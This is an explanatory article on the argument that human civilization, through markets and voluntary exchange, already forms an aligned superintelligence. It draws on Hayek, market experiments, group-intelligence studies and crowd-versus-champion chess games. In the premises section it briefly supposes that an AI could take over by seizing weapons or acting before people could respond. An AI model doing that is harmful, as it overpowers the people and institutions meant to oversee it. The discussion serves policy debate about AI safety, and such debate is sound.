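# Civilization as a decentralized superintelligence: the argument from voluntary exchange

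## The claim, its five premises and where it comes from

Some economists, computer scientists and writers on AI hold that human civilization is already a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all kinds of cognitive task. Its parts are people, firms, universities, courts and a growing number of computer programs. They trade and cooperate mostly by consent, and none directs the rest. Proponents conclude that AI systems should join the existing network of exchange as new members, and that nobody should try to build a single machine to replace it.

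Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson give the fullest version of the argument in *Gaming the Future*, a book published online in 2022 with the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies. Duettmann (2024) then began a simplified revision under the same title on the web forum LessWrong, and its second chapter, *2. Skim the Manual*, followed in January 2025. In the original book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the three authors suggest that "civilization itself is already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". They consider it superintelligent because it combines the intelligence of people and institutions to solve problems better. They consider it aligned, meaning that it acts in the interests of those it is supposed to serve, because voluntary cooperation increasingly prevails in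 it and people agree to a deal only when they expect to gain.

The three authors argue against a plan, which they associate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to build one very powerful AI and make sure it has the right goals. They think the attempt could start a war. Several states have nuclear weapons, and a state that expects a rival's AI to soon take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if no such AI is possible. They also object that the designers would have to settle what is good for humanity before the technology arrives, when philosophers have disagreed about this for thousands of years.

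Peterson, Miller and Duettmann raise a sharper objection in their earlier paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, from about 2017. They argue that anyone who can constrain a powerful AI well enough to give it the right goal could use that ability to set up many AIs that hold each other in check. This assumes that the two jobs require the same skill, which is doubtful. Someone who can give one system a good goal may still be unable to keep a balance among many systems with different owners, because that balance depends on how the systems behave toward each other years after their release.

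In this account, civilization has no utility function, meaning no single ranking of outcomes that it tries to maximize. Peterson and colleagues compare it to a growing thing with a tropism. Civilization grows toward states that its members prefer, as a plant grows toward light, and the later book calls this tendency "paretotropism". Here "aligned" means that the combined effect of many separate bargains moves civilization in a direction people like, not that civilization has their interests as a goal, as a good servant would. The slogan leaves out the 2017 paper's qualifications that this movement is imperfect and that it follows human wishes only to the extent that most dealings are free of coercion. How many dealings are free of coercion is an empirical question.

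### The terms of the argument

The three forms of superintelligence in the table come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarizes them briefly.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | A system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster | A digital mind that gets through a year of a researcher's work in an hour |
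| Collective superintelligence | A system of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or person | A scientific community thousands of times larger than today's and better organized |
| Quality superintelligence | A system at least as fast as a human mind and able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot | A mind that stands to people as people stand to chimpanzees |
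| Singleton | A single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world, able to prevent any challenge to itself | A world government that no army or AI could defy |
| Multipolar order | A world of many independent powers, none of which can overrule all the others | The present system of states |
| Voluntary exchange | A trade or agreement that each party may refuse without being made worse off by the other for refusing | Bob turns down Alice's offer for his cow and keeps the cow in peace |
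| Pareto improvement | A change that makes at least one party better off, by that party's own standards, and nobody worse off | Alice pays $900 for a cow worth $1,000 to her and $800 to Bob, and no neighbor suffers |
| Aligned | Acting in line with the interests or wishes of those the system is supposed to serve | A shopping program that picks what suits its owner over what pays its maker a commission |

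Much of the dispute over the first half of the claim is about what a superintelligence has to exceed. Peterson and colleagues compare civilization with any one individual, which it easily exceeds. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a far higher standard, under which an artificial superintelligence outdoes entire firms, communities and societies as well as every person. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence raises another problem for the claim. If it must outperform every existing group, current civilization cannot qualify, because it is one of those groups and cannot outperform itself.

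The second half of the claim rests on the Pareto improvement, which is stricter than a gain in total welfare because it must leave no one worse off. Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL* gives an example in which Alice wants a change that would benefit her more than it would hurt Bob. Total welfare would rise, but Bob will resist, and because Alice knows this, each has a reason to strike first. If the change left Bob no worse off, both could agree to it. *4. SKIM THE MANUAL* also prefers this test for AI because adding up the welfare of very different kinds of mind may make no sense, while each mind's choices still show what it prefers.

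"Singleton" is a broad term. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine as examples. A singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, and it may only enforce a few background rules. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone adopted it, enforcement worked, and it was detailed enough to coordinate the world's behavior.

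The contrast between a singleton and a voluntary civilization is less clear than *Gaming the Future* suggests. As a defense against future weapons, Peterson and colleagues discuss a network of automatic monitors that watch each other, hold an effective monopoly of force and enforce "rules of voluntarism". This network comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton, though no single party owns it. So the two sides disagree at least as much about who holds the highest power, and how they get it, as about whether such a power should exist. Bostrom lists benefits of a singleton, such as an end to arms races, and one large risk, which is that if the singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. Bostrom guessed that one would probably form eventually.

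### The five premises

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson do not number their premises, but the argument needs five.

1. Exchange puts to use knowledge that no member has. For this to be true, prices, contracts and customs must carry enough of what each person knows for strangers to act on it sensibly.
2. This makes civilization a superintelligence. That takes a measure of intelligence that applies to groups at all, and a bar that civilization clears for some better reason than that the bar is low.
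3. Because exchange is voluntary, civilization serves its members. People must be able to refuse most of the deals that shape their lives, they must judge their own interests tolerably well, and the costs must not fall on outsiders who never agreed.
4. No single system can match it. There must be some limit on single systems that more computing power, more data and more copies would not remove.
5. All this stays true once some members are superhuman AIs. The AIs must remain many, they must find trade more rewarding than force, and humans must still have something to offer or to own.

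These can fail separately. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a case in which the second holds and the third does not. A huge organization of well-coordinated knowledge workers can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but it neglects precautions against catastrophe, grows explosively for a short time, and collapses. With enough ability, the organization would be a collective superintelligence, and its members would still be ruined. So evidence that civilization is clever is not evidence that it is good for the people in it.

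The fourth premise, that no single system can match civilization, is hard to reconcile with the book's fear that one will take over. The two are consistent only if a system could overpower civilization without being better at solving problems, for instance by seizing weapons or acting before anyone could respond. Foresight Institute's chapter suggests this view, since it locates the danger more in the means of harm that an AI or its owners might control than in the AI's intelligence. People keep to voluntary dealing partly because they expect everyone else to. Economists call this a Schelling point, a solution people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it (two strangers who must divide $100 without talking will usually both claim $50). The chapter also acknowledges that one entity could destroy this expectation if it grew so large that the rest of the world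 was not much bigger. Bostrom challenges the fourth premise directly, arguing that some problems may be too interconnected for a loosely joined group to solve piece by piece, yet within reach of a single mind of higher quality.

The three authors have been ambivalent about the fifth premise. The 2017 paper makes its claim about civilization for a "slow takeoff", in which AI improves gradually and in many hands. It agrees with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely, and for that case it offers a strategy of prevention. It also reports a growing concern that human skills would lose most or all of their economic value, and suggests giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. *Gaming the Future* is more hopeful, arguing that AIs that are better than people at everything might still gain by trading with people.

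The practical conclusion, that AI should join civilization and not replace it, depends mainly on the third and fifth premises. Even if the fourth is false and a single machine could out-think the whole world economy, people might still want to keep the economy they have, because its intelligence isn't what makes it serve them. But if the third is false, civilization's unequalled intelligence offers people little reassurance.

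### Where the claim comes from

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that markets use knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no planner could collect. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he broadened the point from prices to the "extended order", the whole network of exchange among strangers, which grows from shared rules rather than a plan. Miller and Drexler (1988) brought the argument into computing the same year. In *Comparative Ecology*, they proposed measuring the intelligence of any system by the range of problems it can solve for an outsider. They imagined a box with a window through which someone passes in problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish solves very few problems, a box with a person in it solves more, and a box containing an industrial civilization solves vastly more. Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, describes a design for software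 in which programs buy processor time and storage from each other, and cites Hayek as its main authority on why this should work.

Peterson and colleagues turned the idea into a position on AI safety around 2017, and Miller gave a talk titled *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* in May 2018. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who wrote the 1988 papers with Miller, described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which superintelligent ability is spread across many task-focused systems. *Gaming the Future* drew on all of this in 2022. In 2025 and 2026 other writers, including the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, described intelligence itself as social.

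In their 1988 papers, Miller and Drexler wrote about idealized markets inside computers, where the rules work like laws of physics and a program could no more steal than a person could travel faster than light. They noted that human markets exist in the midst of government and crime, and they deliberately left those complications out. The book's claim about civilization includes them. Design could guarantee that every exchange in the computer markets was voluntary, but for civilization this has to be established from history and economics.

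The fifth premise now applies to the present as well as the future. As of late 2026, AI agents (systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

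## How prices and rules use knowledge that nobody has in full

The premise that exchange uses knowledge no member has in full comes from a dispute about economic planning. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts an economy depends on exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads, and that the economic problem is to make use of them there. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic.

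Hayek granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He was concerned with knowledge of time and place, such as knowing that a machine is idle, that somebody's skill is going to waste, or that surplus stock is available when a delivery fails. A shipper can earn a living just by knowing which tramp steamers (cargo ships with no fixed route) are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. So the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

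This solves only half the problem, since the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy and his decisions have to fit in with it. Hayek thought that prices supply the missing information. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Its users then buy less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes become more expensive too, and the people who use those adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin without needing to know why, and perhaps only a handful do know.

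Hayek claimed only that these adjustments move people in the right direction, not that they are perfect, and he noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid. Prices also leave out the reasons they change, which can matter for long-term decisions. A factory manager deciding how much tin to use this week can ignore why the price went up, but one deciding whether to rebuild the production line around aluminum would want to know whether the tin mine will reopen in the spring.

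The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* attributes to him the stronger claim that trading creates prices and does not merely reveal them. For example, a shopper thinks a product is overpriced and waits, but then sees it selling fast and realizes she would rather pay the price than go without. Nobody could have collected this information beforehand, because her willingness to pay did not yet exist. The first premise does not need this stronger claim, which matters more for whether a computer could ever replace the market.

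### A market with six people

Suppose three people each want one unit of a good, which they value at 10, 8 and 5. Three others can each supply one unit, at costs of 3, 6 and 9. Each person knows only their own number. At a price of 7, the two people who value the good at 10 and 8 buy it, the two suppliers with costs of 3 and 6 sell it, and the other two people don't trade. The buyers gain 3 and 1 and the sellers gain 4 and 1, for a total of 9. No other set of trades produces a larger total gain, since a third trade would mean spending 9 to supply someone who values the good at 5.

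Any price from 6 to 8 leads to the same two trades, though at exactly 6 or 8 one trader gains nothing and must be willing to trade anyway. A price outside that range tends to move into it. At 5.50, two buyers want a good that only one seller will supply, so the buyer who would otherwise go without does better by offering more. At 8.50, two sellers compete for one buyer, and one of them will accept less. Nobody has to know all six numbers, or even where the range lies.

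In economics, *allocative efficiency* is the share of the possible total gain that traders achieve. Here it is 100% at any price in the range, but the price determines how buyers and sellers split the gain. At a price of 6 the buyers get 6 of the total gain of 9, and at a price of 8 they get 2.

The same six numbers show how a market can go wrong. Suppose one firm replaces all three buyers, values its first, second and third units at 10, 8 and 5, and pays every seller the same price. If it buys two units, it must pay 6 for each and gains 6. If it buys one, it pays only 3 and gains 7. So it buys one, and the total gain falls from 9 to 7. The firm holds back because its own purchases now move the price, not because it lacks knowledge. It may well know more about the market than the three buyers did.

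Or suppose that making each unit does damage worth 3 to a neighbor, an effect economists call an externality. The parties to the less valuable of the two trades still go ahead, because they gain 2 and the neighbor bears the damage. The neighbor's knowledge of that damage is the local kind Hayek had in mind, but the neighbor is neither buying nor selling, so the price doesn't reflect it.

Public goods, which people can enjoy without paying, cause a different problem. Suppose a flood barrier costs 15 to build, and three households value it at 10, 8 and 5, or 23 in total. No household would build it alone, and each has a reason to understate its value and let the others pay. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for people with private information, notes that such projects may need a different kind of institution, such as one that can tax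 the users. Prices therefore reflect what people know about things that someone can own and withhold, and do so best when no trader is large. Much of an economy fits that description, but clean air and protection from epidemics do not.

### How little a market has to communicate

Hayek gave no measure of how much communication a price saves. Economists and computer scientists later developed one, and *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) surveys their results. These researchers assume that everyone is honest and calculate how much people must reveal to reach the best outcome.

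In Segal's simplest case, two people must decide who gets an object that each values at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to whoever values it more. If both announce their values, they send four bits, or four yes-or-no answers. Two bits are enough if Ann says only whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and Bob then says who gets the object. If Ann said "low", Bob takes it unless his own value is 0. If she said "high", he leaves it to her unless his own value is 3.

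A listener can work out a price from this conversation, even though nobody mentions one. If Ann says "low" and Bob takes the object, a price of 1 fits, because at that price Bob would be willing to buy and Ann would be willing not to. Segal shows that, for a large class of problems, any procedure that reliably finds an efficient outcome must reveal enough to construct prices that support it, though these may be more complicated than ordinary prices and may differ from person to person. This result is stronger than Hayek's claim that nobody had yet designed a good alternative, but it does not extend to every goal. If the aim were to give the object to the right person and also to make the two equally well off, no price could be used to confirm that they had succeeded.

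For a whole economy, the main result dates from the 1970s and is due to Leonid Hurwicz and to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter. They considered N people who trade L goods. The goods are finely divisible, and preferences are convex, meaning roughly that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. Someone announces prices and a list of trades, and each person checks only whether his or her own trade is the best one affordable at those prices. As Segal reports, this takes exactly N(L − 1) numbers:

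- L − 1 prices, because one good serves as the unit in which people measure the others
- L − 1 quantities for each person except the last, whose trades follow from everyone else's

A competitive market with 1,000 people and 100 goods can reach an efficient allocation using 99,000 numbers, and each person needs only the 99 prices and his or her own trade. A full description of everyone's preferences would take infinitely many numbers. No other procedure can reach an efficient allocation with fewer than the market uses, provided that small errors in a message cause only small errors in its meaning. Without this condition, one could pack many numbers into the digits of a single one. James Jordan showed that, among procedures that leave nobody worse off than without trade, only the competitive market needs so few numbers (described in Nisan and Segal, 2006, *The communication requirements of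 efficient allocations and supporting prices*).

These results are counts of what people need to confirm a good outcome once someone has proposed it. Finding such an outcome is harder. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls two old objections to the textbook story, in which an auctioneer adjusts prices until supply equals demand. Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that in some simple economies this process never reaches that balance. Hurwicz pointed out in 1972 that traders have reasons to lie to the auctioneer. In the six-person market, the buyer who values the good at 8 gains 1 at a price of 7, but might gain 2 by pretending that 6 is the most he can pay. In a large market one person's lie hardly moves the price, so this problem is most serious when there are few traders.

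Ordinary prices can fail altogether when goods are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart. Suppose a telephone company will pay 10 for two neighboring radio licenses and nothing for just one. A rival will pay 6 for either license but has no use for both. The company should get the pair, since 10 is more than 6. Each license must cost at least 6 to keep the rival from buying it. But then the pair costs at least 12, which is more than the company will pay, so no prices for the two licenses will get both to the company.

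The solution is to put a price on every bundle, but L items make 2^L − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best division between two bidders must convey at least as much information as a complete list of what one bidder would pay for every bundle. Selling everything as a single lot to the higher of two bidders always secures at least half of the possible value, but any procedure that guarantees a larger share needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

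These results describe the worst case, and real bidders may care about only a few bundles. When the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough and the communication stays manageable. The limit also applies to a central planner who has to learn the valuations from the bidders, so it gives planning no advantage over markets. But it narrows Hayek's argument. Prices are a short summary for tin and its substitutes, but somebody has to work out the combination for a railway line and its stations, which are worth little without each other.

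### Rules that nobody designed

Prices are of little use to a buyer who expects the seller to take the money and keep the goods. Late in life, Hayek gave more weight to the rules behind the extended order, commonly called capitalism, in *The Fatal Conceit*. Members of a small band can cooperate because they know each other and want the same things. A tin miner and a factory worker on another continent have no common goal and may never learn of each other's existence. They can still cooperate if each respects other people's property and keeps contracts, because each can then use what he owns and knows for his own ends.

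In Hayek's account, people followed certain traditional rules that they often disliked and could not justify. The groups that happened to follow these rules grew in numbers and wealth relative to others, so the rules spread. If he is right, the rules contain knowledge that no one has in full, because they are the result of a long series of trials that nobody remembers. A merchant who honors a bad bargain benefits from those trials without knowing about them.

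This part of the argument has weaker support than the part about prices. A group can grow rich and numerous through conquest or slavery, so the spread of its rules does not show that they help everyone who lives under them. Evolution also does not have to find the best rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with languages, which are well adapted to their speakers' needs, though it would make no sense to call any one language optimal. A theory about thousands of years of cultural selection is also hard to test. It is easier to test how much rules affect people once they exist, and two economists did so almost by accident.

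### Traders with no intelligence

In a course on computerized trading at Carnegie Mellon University, Shyam Sunder had 12 students trade an imaginary good in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever the two meet. Each student knew only his or her own values or costs. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and Sunder reports that prices quickly settled close to that range. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Although the programs differed widely, their prices also settled in the predicted range, but more slowly.

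The students wanted to compete against their teacher's program, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took one line of code. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the unit is worth to it, and a seller asks a random amount between its cost and $200. These "zero-intelligence" traders have no memory, do not learn and do not try to maximize profit. They only avoid losses. When 12 copies traded with each other, prices fluctuated more than the students' had, but still approached the predicted level. Allocative efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

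In the version they published in 1993, Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of computer programs that traded at random, under five patterns of supply and demand. According to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), students and loss-avoiding programs both came close to 99% efficiency. Programs that could also make losing trades reached about 90%, and their prices never settled. Even the 90% overstates how well these programs traded, because efficiency counts only total gains. When a buyer pays far too much, the seller's gain offsets the buyer's loss.

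Gode and Sunder then worked out which rules were responsible. The main threat to efficiency is that the wrong people trade. In the six-person market, the buyer who values the good at 5 might strike a deal at 4 with the seller whose cost is 3. The best the others can then do is one trade worth 4, so the total gain is 6 instead of 9. If someone hands out goods at random, such mistakes can bring efficiency down to zero or below. Requiring traders to honor their offers and letting the highest bid win raises the worst expected result to 75%. Letting sellers make offers as well as buyers raises it to 81% if traders get several rounds of bidding, but with one round it is only 50%.

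According to Sunder, the two basic rules work because a buyer who places little value on the good can seldom outbid one who values it highly. If their values are close, the buyer with the lower value wins more often, but less is lost when that happens. Sunder concludes that a kind of intelligence is "embedded in the rules and structure of markets". This is good evidence that much of the problem-solving happens outside the traders' heads, though it does not make the market a mind. It also supports Hayek's view of property and contract, because the software made theft impossible and every offer binding.

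Good market rules can replace a lot of intelligence in traders, but how much depends on small details of the rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's 1993 result and traces it to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops one such assumption, that each trade cancels all outstanding offers and everyone then draws a new random price. Without these fresh draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient outcome, and traders who learn do much better than random ones. The double auction still does better than the other sequential procedures in the comparison.

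The experiments also leave out much of what Hayek thought valuable. Each random trader starts with its value or cost, whereas the shipper has to notice the half-empty steamer. The 1993 design did not require anyone to discover a new use for tin. The traders also met in one market, while the extended order consists of many linked ones. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder found in 2000 that efficiency declines when random traders operate across linked markets and hold stocks between them.

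Bubbles are a more serious problem, because they can arise even when nobody lacks the relevant facts. In experiments Ladley describes, people trade an asset that pays a dividend each period and that the experimenter buys back at a fixed price at the end. The asset's value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain, but prices tend to rise above that value early on and crash below it near the end. To model this with near-random traders, John Duffy and Utku Ünver had to tie part of each bid to past prices. People who buy in order to resell bid according to what they expect others to pay, so their bids carry less information about what the asset is worth. Gode and Sunder ruled out this kind of bidding in their markets by forbidding resale.

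## Whether corporations, markets and civilizations are superintelligent

Good market rules let traders who bid at random reach nearly the best possible outcome. A network that adds courts, laboratories and billions of thinking people to such rules should be able to do far more. Whether that makes it a superintelligence depends on the meaning of the word, and the two sides use it for at least four things:

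- **Output beyond any individual.** The system produces things that no single person could, however long that person worked.
- **Breadth.** It does so across nearly all kinds of cognitive task. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and nobody calls it superintelligent.
- **Quality of thought on one hard problem.** When a problem does not divide into parts, like choosing a chess move, the system finds better answers than the best person would.
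- **Unified agency.** It has something like beliefs and goals, keeps them fairly consistent, and acts on them as one.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The ASI would reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, it would take about a year to surpass the 300,000 person-years of work done by a group of 30,000.

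Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at its 2010 level because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The claim about civilization becomes empty in the same way if everything a machine achieves also counts as an achievement of the civilization that contains it, because no machine could then outdo civilization. A fair test therefore has to compare the machine with a civilization that doesn't have it.

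| | Corporation | Market | Civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output beyond any individual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth | Limited to what its staff can do | Narrow: it sets prices and allocates goods | Very wide |
| Quality on one hard problem | About that of its best people | High for some forecasts, otherwise that of whoever takes the job | That of its best people, helped by all earlier work |
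| Unified agency | Partial | None | Very little |
| DeepMind's bar for ASI | Fails | Fails | Passes on some tasks, fails on others |

A corporation fails DeepMind's test almost by definition, since the imaginary group of experts it must beat is about as big as a large corporation or a research field. Civilization has many more experts than that, and better technology than in 2010, so it would easily win at designing a computer chip. But the imaginary group may recruit from all of humanity, and it gets credit for its best member's work wherever that person does better than the team, so civilization can only tie at composing a symphony. Civilization also cannot do most things ten times faster by adding people.

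### What groups add

The case for calling institutions superintelligent starts from how much they produce. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, groups markets and bureaucracies with computers as inventions that handle more information than a human mind can. He argues that all three work by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as prices, form entries or bits, and then finding patterns in them. He thinks people tend to call a system intelligent if it turns information into something more valuable in a way they cannot easily follow. Stock markets fit this description well, and he remarks that nobody would need markets if their workings were predictable.

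This is a low bar, as Danzig acknowledges. He writes that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder" and defends his grouping as useful. The grouping suggests, for example, that people should supervise learning machines as they do junior officials, with probation, audits and the possibility of removal. But it does not imply that a market outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking.

The economist Glen Weyl goes further. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 lecture in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, cultures, democracies and corporations. One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers selected information about the rest of the production process, and the workers used it to improve their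 own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so the managers had to judge which information was likely to matter most. Kaizen is a good example of a group achieving what no member could, but not of Hayek's undirected order, because managers chose what to share.

The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence that groups think better than individuals, and its *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several ways they might. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, which is only a gain in quantity. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors, which is a gain in breadth, but a patient with a rare heart condition still gets a diagnosis only as good as the best cardiologist's.

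Averaging, by contrast, can improve the answer itself. In a 1924 experiment on judging weights, group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. If each person's error is typically about 10 grams and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates will typically be off by about 1 gram. But if everybody also overestimates by 5 grams, perhaps because the object looks heavy, the average stays about 5 grams too high no matter how many people are added.

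Groups also catch mistakes. In a 1932 study that AI Impacts describes, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Larger groups aren't always better, though. In a 1952 study of games of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

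In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues published the best-known modern study of whether a group can have a general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiating over scarce resources and playing checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals from the same pattern. A group's general ability correlated only weakly with its members' intelligence, and more strongly with how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

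Other psychologists disputed both findings. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the published data and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation in how groups performed on most tasks. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new experiments and found that a group's intelligence depended mainly on the intelligence of its members. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found the general factor again. The way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

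This dispute bears on whether a measure of intelligence applies to groups, and the pooled data suggest that one does. But the studies compare small groups with each other, so they could not have shown that a group exceeds the best individual at nearly everything. A civilization also differs from a small group in more than size.

### Problems that do not divide

The main case against treating corporations as superintelligences appears in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site whose articles on AI alignment are mostly by Yudkowsky. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares designing an airliner with playing the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more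 than find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion.

A simple calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose each person offers one idea and the ideas vary in quality along a bell curve, with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the group always picks its best idea, the expected result is:

| People | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|
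| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |
| 8 billion | 196 |

The first ten people add 23 points, while going from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds only 9. Even these figures are overestimates, because people with the same education tend to have the same ideas, and a group cannot always tell which idea is best. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake. A committee of such experts would have rejected the move if one of them had proposed it.

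In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against anyone who wanted to take part. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) is partly an insider's account, because Peter Marko coordinated the volunteers on the World Team. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and the public voted. An estimated three million people visited the site, and the number of voters soon grew to about 5,000. At least 90 percent of the voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The others met on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts, so in practice Kasparov was playing a small group of analysts and a large group of voters.

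The World Team played well. Its tenth move was new to chess and surprised Kasparov. One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the bulletin board's analysis and argued for its conclusions, and the voters took her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On one of those moves, her choice won by 42.61 percent to 42.14. The World Team could still have drawn the game after 50 moves, but Kasparov won on move 62, four months after the game began.

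Many participants blamed the voting. On move 51 the analysts' choice got 34 percent of the vote and lost to a weaker move with 39 percent. Some people then claimed to have stuffed the ballot box. Microsoft, the host, replied that this was impossible, but a participant, Martin Sims, showed that he could produce 5 percent of a vote by himself. On move 58 Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email problem, and voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

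Neither incident decided the game. Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after move 51 and already lost before move 58. The losing mistake was move 54, which Krush and the bulletin board had recommended. Another coach, Etienne Bacrot, had proposed a move that would have held the draw. The World Team failed to recognize that his move was better, and this problem is harder to fix than a faulty ballot.

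Kasparov did not play entirely alone, since he used a chess program and sometimes consulted two assistants. He said he had never put so much effort into a game. Marko and Haworth report that his analysis just after the game missed the winning route, which could have taken another 83 moves. The game therefore shows that about 5,000 voters, with several grandmasters among their advisers, played at roughly the level of the best individual.

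Later games support the same conclusion. In 2024 the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 29 days (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drew with a crowd of 143,000 after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). Carlsen told TarjeiJS that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" but had not always chosen the most enterprising moves (*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). If a team's skill at chess grew in proportion to its size, Carlsen would have had no chance.

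Markets do better at forecasting. Arbital calls a system "epistemically efficient" relative to people if nobody can spot a predictable error in its estimates. The share prices of large companies come close to this, because anyone who noticed an error could profit by trading on it, which would correct the price. The companies themselves fall short of it, and their share prices often drop right after they do something stupid. A system is "instrumentally efficient" if nobody can improve on its choices, and no known way of organizing people achieves that.

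A commenter on AI Impacts' article gives an example of the limit. Someone could spend $100 million making an asset market highly active and still be unable to get from it a nuclear power plant design that no engineer could improve. Engineers can be paid through a market to produce a design, but then they do the thinking inside a firm. Another commenter replies that efficiency is relative, so an institution may be efficient compared with existing rivals without being perfect. That is a fair answer if the question is how to control powerful institutions, but the commenter is conceding that corporations fall far short of the standard Yudkowsky has in mind for machines.

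AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered Einstein's theory of general relativity. No one can test this, and Einstein had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. But civilization also had Einstein, the universities that taught him and the nineteenth-century geometry he needed. On a single hard problem, then, civilization is about as good as the best person it can find and equip. This is better than a randomly chosen team but still a human level of thinking, and it works only if others recognize the person or the idea.

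### Improvement over generations

Civilization's great advantage over a team of chess voters is time. A chess team has to find its move within a day or so, while a society can keep the best technique that anyone found and start from there in the next generation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich described this process in a simple model in 2004. Each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person at some craft. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. The copies vary, with a spread of β, so an occasional learner ends up better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

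−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. The logarithm grows slowly, so extra people add little in any one generation, just as they add little to the best idea in a chess team. But if the sum is even slightly positive, the gains accumulate for as long as the society lasts. If it is negative, the society gradually loses the skill. When α is 7 times β, the break-even population is about 616. For a craft that is harder to copy, with α at 9 times β, it is about 4,550.

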